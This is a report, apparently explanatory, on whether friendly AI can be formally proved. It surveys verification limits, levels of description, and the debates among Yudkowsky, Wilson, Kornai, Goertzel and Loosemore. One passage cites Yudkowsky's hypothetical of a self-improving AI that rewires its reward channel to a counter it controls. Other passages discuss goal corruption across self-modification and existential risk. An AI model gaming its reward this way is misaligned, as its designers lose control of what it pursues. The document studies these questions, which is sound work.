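# Can a friendly AI be proved friendly at the level of its design, or only at the level of its low-level computation?

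## What a proof about an AI system says, and at which level

Friendly AI is a term from the early 2000s for an artificial intelligence that reliably acts for human good. Most researchers now call this aim alignment. Several people who used the older term hoped to prove mathematically that a system was friendly, with proofs like those engineers already produced for processors and small critical programs. Others answered that no proof about a computer could establish such a property. Much of the disagreement is about which description of the system the proof should cover. An engineer can describe the same machine as circuits, as code, as a design whose parts have functions, or by its effects on the people around it, and a theorem about one description may not hold for another.

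A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language. Each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements, so a computer can check the list line by line without understanding the subject. A system of rules is sound if the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. In a sound system, the conclusion is true whenever the axioms and assumptions are true. The proof does not establish whether they are true of a physical machine, which is an empirical question.

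To prove a program correct, someone must first write a specification, a formal statement of what counts as correct. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the program and specification disagree, engineers ordinarily change the program. When a scientific model disagrees with the thing it describes, the model has to change. Formal verification is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system, as described, meets its specification. One method derives the specification from axioms that describe the program, and another searches through all the states that a model of the program can enter. A proof can cover every input at once, whereas testing runs the program on only some inputs, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked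 that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

However, the proof covers them only as the description represents them. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He proposed the name "relative consistency" instead. Suppose a programmer wants to factor numbers and writes the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". She writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but she forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. If she excludes it, the next version may return −1 and −14.

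Smith's larger example was the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which signalled a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960, after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would probably not have helped, because the designers would have based both the program and the specification on a model of the sky that left out radar reflections from the moon.

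### Levels of description

A level of description is one way of describing a system, with its own vocabulary. The best-known set of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises them: the computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution; the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution; and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Arithmetic describes it at the computational level, and captures shoppers' expectation that the total will be the same whatever order their items are rung up in. A procedure for adding digit by digit belongs to the algorithmic level, and the gears or transistors belong to the implementation level.

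In this report, *low-level computation* means what the machine does, described in terms of instructions, circuit states or numerical weights. The *design level* describes the machine in terms of parts that have functions, such as a search over plans, a model of the world or a goal. Marr's vocabulary can cause confusion here because his "computational" level is the top one.

Three levels are also too few for some purposes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, objects that Marr's implementation level groups together very different things, and splits it into three. For software, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a longer series of levels, from the customer's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution. Each level defines what the one below it must achieve. On this account, correctness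 is a relation between two levels, so a claim that a program is correct is incomplete unless it specifies both.

The notation of a proof does not determine its level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that in cognitive science, using a particular formalism does not commit a researcher to a level of analysis. The formula x ≤ b, for example, may be about a family's money or about two registers, the small stores inside a processor that each hold one number.

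### A purchasing program

One example is a program that buys supplies for its owner. In machine code, the processor adds the numbers in registers A and B, compares the sum with the number in register C, and skips a block of instructions if the sum is larger. Money does not appear in this description. In the design, A is the total spent so far, B is the price of the next item, C is the budget, and the block of instructions places an order. The designers want the property "total spending never exceeds the budget". The owner's purpose in running the program is that it buys only what the owner would want.

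It is easy to prove that a processor running this machine code enters the block only if the result of the addition is no larger than C, whatever numbers the registers contain. The proof covers all 2⁹⁶ combinations of numbers that the 32-bit registers can hold, which are far too many to test.

Getting from the theorem about the machine code to a claim about the budget takes further assumptions. The number in A has to match what the owner has really spent, including tax and delivery, in the currency of the budget. The program has to update A after every order, and no other part of the program may place orders. Addition in the machine also has to agree with the addition of money, which it does only while the sums fit in the register. The largest number a signed 32-bit register can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose the program counts in cents, with $20 million already spent, a budget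 of $21 million and an item at $2 million. The true sum is 2,200,000,000 cents, but the register overflows and holds −2,094,967,296. Since that is below the budget, the program places the order and the owner goes $1 million over, even though the theorem about the machine code is still true.

Programmers have made this mistake in real software. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported it in binary search, a standard routine for finding an entry in a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, and Bloch had written another for the Java library. Both computed the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum, which is correct for integers of any size but fails on the machine once the sum exceeds 2³¹ − 1. The error in the textbook went unnoticed for two decades, and the one in the Java library remained for about nine years before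 it broke someone's program. Bentley's proof held at the higher level of description and failed at the lower, the reverse of the purchasing case, but in both cases the mismatch is between the number in the design and the number in the register. Bentley had warned readers that his proof was "still unfinished by some standards", as a column in Communications of the ACM notes.

Even if every assumption in the proof holds and the program never overspends, it may not do what the owner wants. It could spend the whole budget on ink for a printer the owner sold last year, because the budget rule excludes only one kind of unwanted purchase. Doing what the owner wants may also mean breaking the rule. An owner whose boiler fails in December may be glad if the program goes over budget to replace it.

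Smith saw a pressure on designers to specify a system's internal actions, because human behaviour is hard to specify. They end up proving that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line by 3 volts, when what mattered was that it should launch a missile only if the attack is real.

### Stating, proving and carrying over

People debating provable friendliness often treat three questions as one: at which level we can state friendliness exactly, at which level we can prove it, and whether a proof at one level carries over to another.

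The budget rule is fairly easy to state at either level. The design contains orders and totals, and the rule is a short sentence about them. Machine code has no term for spending, but a statement about numbers can express the rule once someone has specified what the registers represent. The owner's wishes are hard to state exactly at any level, and human good is much harder. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979), in an attack on program verification, quoted the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how someone who offers a precise definition in place of a vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same.

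A proof can show that an AI meets a formal definition without showing that it will do what its designers meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the most prominent advocate of Friendly AI, gave an example in *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005). He imagined a self-improving AI that provably maximises its "reward channel", which its designers picture as a big green button. The AI might redirect the channel to an internal counter that it can raise at will. It would still fit the formal definition, but the designers would have "proved something unhelpful".

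Proving the budget rule is a separate step, and it takes a few lines. Spending starts at zero. The program places an order only if the new total stays within the budget, and nothing else in the program spends money. By induction on the number of orders, the total never exceeds the budget. A property like this, which is true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an invariant. Rice's theorem is relevant to proving such properties because it limits general methods for judging arbitrary programs.

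In a chat that mailing-list member Metaqualia (2004) reproduced in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, Yudkowsky held that mathematical proof can maintain an invariant only over the parts of reality that an AI controls almost deterministically, such as its own transistors. The effects of its actions in the outside world remain uncertain.

To apply a proof about the design to the machine code, someone has to supply a refinement proof, which shows that the design allows every behaviour of the code. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means matching each state of the machine to a state in the specification so that every step of the machine matches a permitted step. Overflow breaks this match because the total is 2,200,000,000 in the design but a negative number in the register.

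The code still runs on a physical chip. The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that deduction can prove a program correct relative to its specification, but can never prove the physical system correct. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle answers a claim that verification is impossible by distinguishing the code that creates signals on a device from the program as a mathematical object with an exact meaning. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't answer Fetzer's objection about the device.

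An encryption system can be insecure even when a proof about it is correct. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* cites Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that an attacker could invert his encryption only by factoring a large number, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Attackers can also sometimes break an encryption system by measuring the power that the computer draws, which security proofs usually leave out.

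A proof about how the design affects the owner's life would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the program's outputs affect its surroundings.

It helps to identify which question an objection concerns. The objection that nobody can define human good is about stating, while the objection that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules of the parts is about carrying over and would remain even if we had a perfect definition.

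### Who does the proving

The human designers may write the proof before they switch the system on, or the AI may write one each time it changes its own code. Suppose the purchasing program rewrites its ordering routine to run faster. The designers' proof covers only the old routine, so either they or the program must prove that the new one stays within the budget before the program adopts it.

Yudkowsky had the second arrangement in mind. He defined friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant that a recursively self-improving system can be proved to obey, and he wanted the system to verify its own code. He divided the work into four problems: finding a class of invariants that permits such proofs, building a system that proves it follows a given invariant, finding a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant, and intending something good. Most of this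 falls to people, though he hoped the AI could also check the translation, with perhaps 90 per cent confidence, compared with near certainty about the behaviour of transistors. MIRI suggests that if he ever spoke of a "provably friendly" AI, he probably meant proofs about its internal structure, which would raise confidence in its friendliness, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

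Both provers can make mistakes. In 2009, researchers broke a digital signature scheme that others had published with a security proof two years earlier, because a four-page argument contained an error that nobody had noticed. Machine checking removes most such errors, but it requires trusting the checker, which is at least a small program and easier to verify than the system under examination. Machine-checked proof attracted Yudkowsky for a system that rewrites itself many times because errors do not accumulate. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

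There are four main views on these questions. Advocates of proof at the design level hold that people can build a system around an exactly stated goal and prove that the goal survives every change the system makes to itself. Critics such as the AI researcher Richard Loosemore deny that any such proof can cross from one level to the other. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) argued that working intelligences are complex systems whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from their local rules, so absolute guarantees of friendliness are impossible. A third group would prove statements about a system's effects on people and things, relative to an explicit model of the world. A fourth group, considering systems that contain no explicit symbols for goals or people, would settle for a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure only under stated assumptions.

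## The case for proving things about the design

In an essay called *Knowability of FAI*, Yudkowsky described a theorem under which the AI running on a chip "will always try to be Friendly", provided the chip's transistors behave as they should. The theorem would cover the search by which the AI picks its actions, but not what those actions lead to. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute did not expect to prove that an AI would have good effects on the world.

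Proving this would first require an exact definition of "try to be Friendly". Yudkowsky wanted the definition to contain the AI's complete criterion for choosing an action, including how it learns a model of reality from experience and identifies the parts of that model that matter to its goal. All of this happens inside the chip, so a proof could in principle cover it. He accepted that the physical machine might still go wrong, for instance if cosmic rays hit all the transistors at exactly the wrong time and overwrote the program with an evil one.

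*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting Deep Blue might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, even though nobody can tell from the inspection that it will beat Kasparov.

For the purchasing program, the corresponding theorem would be that it always places the order that best serves the owner's wishes according to its model of the owner's life. If the model still includes a printer the owner sold last year, the program will buy ink for it, and the theorem will still be true. The theorem does rule out a program that has recorded the sale but buys the ink anyway because some line of its code favours large orders.

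Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted mistakes of the first kind because an AI can recover from them. If a tactic fails, the AI can update its model and try again. But an AI whose goal has changed has no reason to restore the old goal, because it now judges its options by the new one.

The theorem's conclusion about the design depends on a premise about transistors. A full proof would therefore also need refinement proofs from the search down to the logic gates, so a proof about the design could not replace one about the low-level computation.

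Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes even multiplication, and some critics thought this ruled out proving that an AI's design is friendly. Yudkowsky (2006) replied, in a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. Civil engineers likewise design a particular bridge to carry a 30-ton vehicle, with a safety margin, and don't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry one. The reply correctly answers the objection from Rice's theorem, but it assumes that some design for a general intelligence is as easy to understand as a bridge or a multiplier.

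### A million changes to the code

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's ability to change its goals does not give it a motive to change them. He was answering a common objection to Friendly AI, that an AI able to rewrite its own code would delete any goal its designers had given it. He and his colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI that can correctly predict the result of a change to itself should refuse changes to its goals for the same reason.

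That leaves changes the AI makes by mistake, for which Yudkowsky's chapter drew its comparison with chips. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so it is worth proving the design correct beforehand. The theorem-proving programs of 2006 could not find such a proof on their own, because the number of possible steps to search grew exponentially, and people could not reliably check a proof of ten billion steps. So engineers guided the proof by choosing the intermediate results, and a machine verified every step. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI might do both, inventing large changes to its own code as an engineer would and checking them as reliably as a proof-checking program.

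The comparison has limits. Multiplication, unlike human good, has an exact definition that nobody disputes, and a chip stays the same after it leaves the factory.

The case for proof rests mainly on how small risks accumulate. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI may need to make a million code changes in a row without any having catastrophic effects. Suppose each change has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goal. The chance that the goal survives *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, then *np* is 1 and the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. For a 99 per cent chance, *np* has to be about 0.01, so each of the million changes can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million.

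Testing can hardly establish that the risk of failure is below one in a hundred million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about 300 million representative trials without a failure.

Machine-checked proofs from the same axioms do not accumulate risk in this way, because they all depend on the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the axioms are true, the checker works and the definition of the goal is right. The goal then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, and the same chance of surviving a billion.

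In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) said they were interested in proof for this reason, and not to gain a feeling of absolute safety. They limited the claim to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the goal, and to the early stages of self-modification, which take place inside the highly predictable environment of a chip. For those changes, they thought "something like mathematical reasoning" might be appropriate.

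The phrase is suitably cautious, because the arithmetic does not strictly require formal proof. It assumes that the risk is the same at every change. When the risk varies, the chance of survival is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*), which stays well above zero if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first change has a 1 per cent risk and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow. An AI that quickly became better at checking its own work might therefore keep its goal without proving anything. But it might not improve that quickly, and it would make its earliest and riskiest changes when it was least able to check them.

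### Wilson's structural verification

Michael Wilson, an AI developer who shared much of the institute's position, described what a provable design would need. He wrote *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005) for a mailing list where several people thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities, would have to depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from its parts.

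Wilson required only that the system's optimisation targets, the outcomes it steers towards as a whole, predictably stay within a certain region. He did not want to predict particular actions or thoughts, and he agreed that anyone who tried to predict much more than the targets would fail. He was happy with any unpredictable behaviour inside the system that stayed within this constraint.

He also separated friendliness structure from friendliness content. Content is the goal we want the AI to pursue, and proposals on the list ranged from hedonism to an extrapolation of what humanity would want. Structure is whatever keeps the AI pursuing a goal once it has one. Wilson was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about content but supported his work on structure. He saw no conflict because the theory of structure would apply to any attempt to verify that a powerful AI will do something specific.

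The separation makes the mathematics more manageable, because researchers can work on how to preserve a goal without first settling what is good. But an AI with a harmful goal and a perfect structural proof would pursue that goal reliably.

The two are also harder to separate once the AI has to learn its values. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not want a fixed list of moral rules, because an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. They suggested that an AI might instead learn human values by observing and questioning people, or do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. In that case the structural proof would show that the AI keeps its rule for learning values, but what it came to value would depend on what it encountered in the world.

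To make the proof feasible, Wilson proposed building the AI from components that keep a property when combined. In his design the property was rationality, in a technical sense he did not fully define. Any set of rational components joined within a rational framework would form a rational system. He would ensure this by restricting how components can interact.

The purchasing program shows why the restriction is necessary. Suppose it has two ordering routines and has spent $60 of a $100 budget. Each routine checks the total before it orders, so it provably stays within the budget when it runs alone. But if both read the total at the same moment, each can order a $30 item, which brings the spending to $120. A rule that only one routine may use the total at a time removes the fault. With that rule, an engineer can add a third or a hundredth routine without proving everything again.

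Wilson's requirements excluded most of the powerful techniques he knew. A compatible system had to be "Bayesian from the ground up", meaning it would handle all uncertain beliefs by the rules of probability. That made genetic algorithms and neural networks with changing connections difficult or impossible to use, because such methods do not reliably satisfy constraints. At first the requirements seemed to him too demanding for any practical design to meet. After more research he came to believe there were acceptable replacements for the excluded techniques, but he offered this as personal opinion.

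He thought that a verifiable AGI was probably possible with unlimited computing power. The critical question was whether any design that satisfied the theory could run on a real computer in a reasonable time, and he knew of nobody else who was working on it. If verification turned out to be impossible, he would accept the best probabilistic methods available, perhaps after people had first used technology to increase their own intelligence. He conceded that someone could probably build an AI without any of this, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he thought that doing so was a very bad idea.

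### A proof that would bind any rational agent

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the mathematician András Kornai (2014) tried to obtain a guarantee without choosing a design. He started from mathematical impossibility. An AI that tries to square the circle with ruler and compass will fail, whatever its preferences are and however it rewrites its code. Kornai wanted to bind AIs to a moral principle in the same way.

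Kornai took the principle from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose 1978 argument applies to anyone who can reason and act for a purpose. An agent that acts voluntarily for a purpose regards that purpose as good by its own standards. It needs freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all, so it must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Other agents can claim the same right on the same grounds. Gewirth concluded that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, or else contradict itself. If the argument is sound, it applies to a superintelligent AI too. Kornai accepted that the principle would not make an AI work for human benefit, and wanted it only to prevent an existential threat.

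Kornai estimated that safety requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, a far stricter standard than one failure in a hundred million. Physicists know their best-measured quantities to only about 12 digits, so he ruled out any physical safety device. He also distrusted ordinary mathematics, estimating at least one serious error per million published papers. That left short, machine-checked proofs. For one basic theorem about finite groups, a checked proof took two people two weeks and 350 lines. A harder theorem in the same field took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years and about 170,000 lines. Gewirth's argument runs to 380 pages, or 60 in outline, and Kornai proposed formalising it as a research programme.

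Even a flawless formal proof would not guarantee that an AI acts on its conclusion. The comparison with squaring the circle is misleading here. An AI cannot square the circle whatever it believes, but it can harm people while believing that it ought not to, or it can decline to draw that conclusion. Kornai saw the difficulty and remarked that agents live and function in a self-contradicted state all the time. An AI would also have to recognise humans as agents, and it might not, just as people readily deny that status to goldfish. Wilson's theorem would describe how a particular AI chooses its actions, so it would establish that the AI obeys its goal. Kornai would also need a theorem of this kind, about the AI's design, to show that the AI acts on what it has proved.

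### Goertzel's objection and MIRI's concession

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI himself, disputed the need for proof. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the institute's central fear, so he constructed one. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly architecture will probably improve itself very rapidly, and will probably become superhuman as a result. Most possible designs for such a system do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy or alive. Goertzel granted that this reasoning makes sense given its premises, but he rejected the premises.

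His reconstruction separates assumptions that the arithmetic combines. The figure of 37 per cent assumes a long series of self-modifications in which nobody can intervene. If AI develops slowly and people can inspect and repair it between changes, a corrupted goal need not be permanent. It is also less dangerous if many different goals are compatible with human welfare. Goertzel's objection therefore makes proof less urgent but does not show that it is impossible.

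In 2005 he had questioned whether proof is possible. In a passage that Wilson quoted, he described unpredictable emergence as behaviour of a whole system that people could in principle predict from its parts, but only through an extremely difficult computation. Wilson answered that designers can avoid this computation for the one property they care about by restricting how the parts interact. Loosemore's attack on the whole approach starts from the same difficulty and goes further.

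The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. That year its director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded in MIRI's post on security proofs that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because the specification may leave something out and the proof may contain an error. He thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it requires a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. He still valued proofs as more precise than any other method and a useful complement to testing.

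Muehlhauser still considered proof necessary, writing that an AI proved correct might work but one without a proof definitely won't. The second claim is much stronger than the arithmetic supports, because it rules out any other way of keeping the risks small. He also narrowed the task by suggesting that early AGIs might have several layers, and that only the top one, which controls the others, would need to be suitable for proof.

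### From designed agents to trained networks

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained which parts of an AI he wanted to be rigorous. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked him to imagine a system assembled from 80 modules like Lego bricks, and to say at what level of processing its overall goals start to matter. Amodei thought Yudkowsky seemed to be saying the very lowest level, and didn't see why.

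In reply, Yudkowsky asked for rigour mainly where the system modifies itself or sets its own policy, because an error there can distort the goals of every later version. Other parts could be much looser. For example, if a reliable checker examines every proof, it hardly matters which program suggested it. He was also basically happy to attach a vision system trained on data with a well-understood algorithm, provided it supplied only beliefs and made no policy decisions. But he was much more pessimistic about taking a large AI built without these divisions and adding a friendly architecture afterwards.

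Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, doubted that a capable system needs a distinct part that sets policy. He pointed out that almost no decision in the brain comes from a single place, and argued that this makes the brain robust. Yudkowsky thought this robustness extended only a little beyond the circumstances in which the brain evolved, and noted that people cannot edit their own code.

MIRI's technical work at the time was a long way from a usable design. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied simplified agents that approve the construction of successors with the same goal. The most direct approach ran into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, and they found only partial ways around it. They had no general solution for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. They admitted that their models were very far from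 a realistic AI, but compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power. Someone who can't do even that, they argued, doesn't yet understand the problem well enough to build Deep Blue.

One reader of the draft objected that AI might take any of perhaps 10¹⁰ different forms, so research on a single form would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a definite model at least lets people say exactly what it cannot do. Later developments support the reader's objection. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, in which a training procedure adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. Those weights determine both what the system perceives and what it does next, so training now produces the part that Yudkowsky most wanted to design.

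At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky attributed his grim outlook mainly to technical difficulties rather than problems of coordination, and said he saw "no obvious winnable position". In 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

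In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the network it produces, and they cannot give the network a goal of their choosing. The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose is an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, not a proof of friendliness.

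The reasoning about accumulated risk still applies to trained systems. If one model helps to train the next, each round of training is another chance for the goal to change, and training alters far more of the system than rewriting a routine does. Better theorem-proving programs could reduce the work needed for Wilson's kind of proof, but someone would still have to identify what in the network's weights, if anything, corresponds to its goal.

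## The objection that proofs and goals belong to different levels

In October 2005 Richard Loosemore told SL4, a mailing list that hosted many of the early arguments about Friendly AI, that "proofs are for mathematicians". He said that asking for a proof about the behaviour of an AGI was like asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Biologists know the rules of evolution well and would all bet against such a tree, but they cannot prove from mutation and selection that it is impossible. Loosemore thought that anyone trying to prove an AI friendly from its code would be in the same position. Wilson quoted Loosemore's remark in order to answer it.

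He gave the full argument the following year. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, started from systems made of many simple, nearly identical units that compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically. Others settle into a fixed state as soon as someone switches them on, and stay there. A few show ordered behaviour, and he kept the name "complex adaptive systems" for those. Their order often does not seem to follow, by any mathematics people have, from the rules of the units. His argument about friendliness runs roughly as follows:

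1. A general intelligence that works will be a complex adaptive system.
2. In a complex adaptive system, nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules that the parts follow.
3. Goals, including friendliness, are features of the behaviour of the whole.
4. So a proof about the rules of the parts cannot guarantee that the system is friendly.

The second premise is the local-global gap. Loosemore argued for the first two premises and assumed the third. He concluded that "guarantees are impossible" and that looking for them was a waste of time. He still thought that people could build an AGI, and he allowed that there could be other evidence of its friendliness, which he later hoped to find in statistics. In a postscript he admitted that the first premise was a forecast, and said it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if a fully built AGI turned out not to be complex in his sense.

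The gap can appear on a small scale in the purchasing program. Suppose one routine orders ink whenever there are fewer than two cartridges in the cupboard, another returns anything the owner has not used for a month, and the owner has sold the printer. The program will buy ink, return it and buy it again indefinitely, with the owner paying the courier each time. Neither routine contains a rule to repeat this cycle, but anyone who reads the two together can predict it, so behaviour that appears in none of the rules may still be derivable from them. Loosemore needed the stronger claim that in a working intelligence nobody could derive such behaviour from the rules.

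### From no formula to no guarantee

To support the second premise, Loosemore wrote that the problems people can solve analytically are a "pitiably small corner" of all possible systems, and that it is trivially easy to write down equations nobody can solve. He believed that some of these equations are impossible to solve, not just difficult. He argued that if mathematicians already despair of solving certain nonlinear differential equations, they have little hope with a system of millions of adapting units.

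This is true of complete solutions, but a guarantee seldom needs one. Nobody has a usable general formula for the motion of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, but it is easy to prove from the equations of motion that their total energy never changes. Likewise, a proof of friendliness would have to establish only one property of the AI's behaviour and could leave the rest unpredicted, which is how Wilson had described the task. The argument works only if its second premise is that nobody can derive even that one property, and Loosemore's remarks about insoluble equations do not show this.

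Mathematicians have also derived the overall behaviour of some adaptive systems. The perceptron, one of the earliest learning machines, sorts inputs into two classes by adding up weighted evidence, and it adjusts its weights by a simple rule after each mistake. By the early 1960s, researchers had proved that if any setting of the weights sorts the training examples correctly with some margin, the rule will find a correct setting after a limited number of mistakes. Loosemore could answer that a perceptron is too simple to be a complex system in his sense, and he would probably be right. But if a system stops counting as complex once somebody has derived its behaviour, the second premise is true by definition, and his argument depends entirely on the first premise, that a working AGI will be a complex system.

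As evidence for the first premise, he wrote that whenever people had put adaptive mechanisms into a system and run it, the system had become chaotic, dead or complex. His main target was the Bayesian approach, whose proponents build an AI from parts that update their beliefs by the rules of probability and expect the whole to reason in the same way. Researchers who studied complex systems had never seen one whose global behaviour matched its local mechanisms, so he thought a Bayesian AGI would be a "freak". He compared the attempt to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit if one looks at only a few. A Bayesian system might run well on well-structured knowledge entered by a programmer, then gradually seize up as it learned more.

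Yudkowsky had offered to take any three subtleties of real intelligence and describe how Bayesian reasoning would reproduce them, given infinite computing power. Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer. They could fit any observed path of a planet with enough epicycles, or circles moving on circles, but planets do not move by epicycles. The comparison works against someone who claims that the human mind is Bayesian inside, but less well against an engineer, who can choose the mechanism instead of having to discover it. Yudkowsky's reliance on infinite computing power was a weakness, because a physical machine has to use approximations. Loosemore expected the complexity to enter with the extra machinery for learning new concepts and connecting them to the senses. He asked his opponents to build a system that did this without becoming complex, and nobody on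 the list could show him one.

### Descriptions in terms of goals

The third premise, that goals belong to the whole system, resembles an account by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Newell observed that people can often predict what a system will do from its goals and knowledge, without knowing how it works inside. They assume that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Newell treated goals and knowledge as a separate level of description, above the level of programs and data structures.

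A description of this kind leaves the mechanism almost entirely open. A chess program described only by its goal of winning and its knowledge of the rules might search millions of positions, look up moves in an enormous table or run a trained network. The description also does not settle what the program will do. The rules of chess logically determine which moves are best, so a program that used everything implied by its knowledge would play perfectly, and no real program does. Newell accepted that predictions at the knowledge level are often incomplete for reasons like this.

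Newell's account creates a difficulty for a proof that works part by part. An engineer can work out what a circuit does from its gates and the wires between them. At the knowledge level, a system has goals and knowledge but no parts with rules for combining them, so this method cannot be used. Yudkowsky's proposed theorem avoided the difficulty by applying one level down, to a design with an explicit search and an explicit criterion for choosing actions, where the goal has a location. Whether Loosemore's third premise holds then depends on whether the particular machine, as a whole, pursues the goal written in that location. The purchasing program with the two ink routines does not pursue its written goal as a whole.

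Most properties that programmers verify automatically are far below either level. Java programs usually reach a computer as bytecode, a compact set of instructions, which the computer can check before running it. The check ensures, for example, that an instruction for adding two whole numbers never receives a piece of text. It covers every possible run of the program and is useful for security. But a program that spends its owner's savings on ink can still pass, because the check doesn't test whether the program keeps to a budget.

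### Wilson's answer to Loosemore

Wilson agreed with much of the criticism. He thought it was a mistake to conclude that logical reasoning must be the basic mechanism of a mind just because people reason logically. He called this "layer collapse" and said that at least a third of the AI books on his shelf already warned against it. He thought the only people on the list who might still be making the mistake were the team behind Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Other designs based on logic avoided it, so Loosemore was attacking a position that few of his opponents held.

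He answered the remark about trees by saying that an AGI that people can verify will resemble software more than an organism. A tree comes from a process that never had to make its workings clear to anyone. An engineer can choose a design because its parts combine in ways she can follow, and Wilson's rules for combining components were an attempt to find such a design. The local-global gap remains for systems that people allow to grow, but on this view an AGI does not have to be one of them.

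Loosemore was not persuaded. He told Wilson that Wilson and his colleagues were taking exactly the approach he was criticizing, and asked when Wilson had last built a complete AGI and tested whether it stayed stable while learning in a real environment. Wilson replied that nobody had done so, himself included, and that this made it an odd standard for research. He answered the charge that work on Friendly AI was armchair speculation by saying that there was no finished theory yet and that formal theories come out of years of work on earlier, partial ones, and he compared the work with theoretical physics.

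Neither man could point to a working system, so the exchange could not settle whether an intelligent design with traceable parts exists. Wilson also argued that verifiable designs would make better use of computers, because computers are built to run formal software and not to simulate organisms. That prediction has held up poorly. The neural networks that now lead the field run on processors that carry out huge numbers of similar multiplications at once, which suits systems made of many simple, nearly identical units. Loosemore's description of a working AI fits these networks better than Wilson's does. This is evidence about which kind of system people found easier to build, and Wilson's kind may still be possible.

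### The Game of Life

Loosemore's own test case for the local-global gap was Conway's Game of Life, which he called one of the most trivial systems anyone can think of. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each live or dead, with eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

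These rules contain no description of the objects they produce. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps sending out gliders. The first one found, in 1970, produces a glider every 30 generations. Loosemore asked whether any set of equations could derive descriptions of all such regular forms from the rules of the game, and answered that the function "does not exist".

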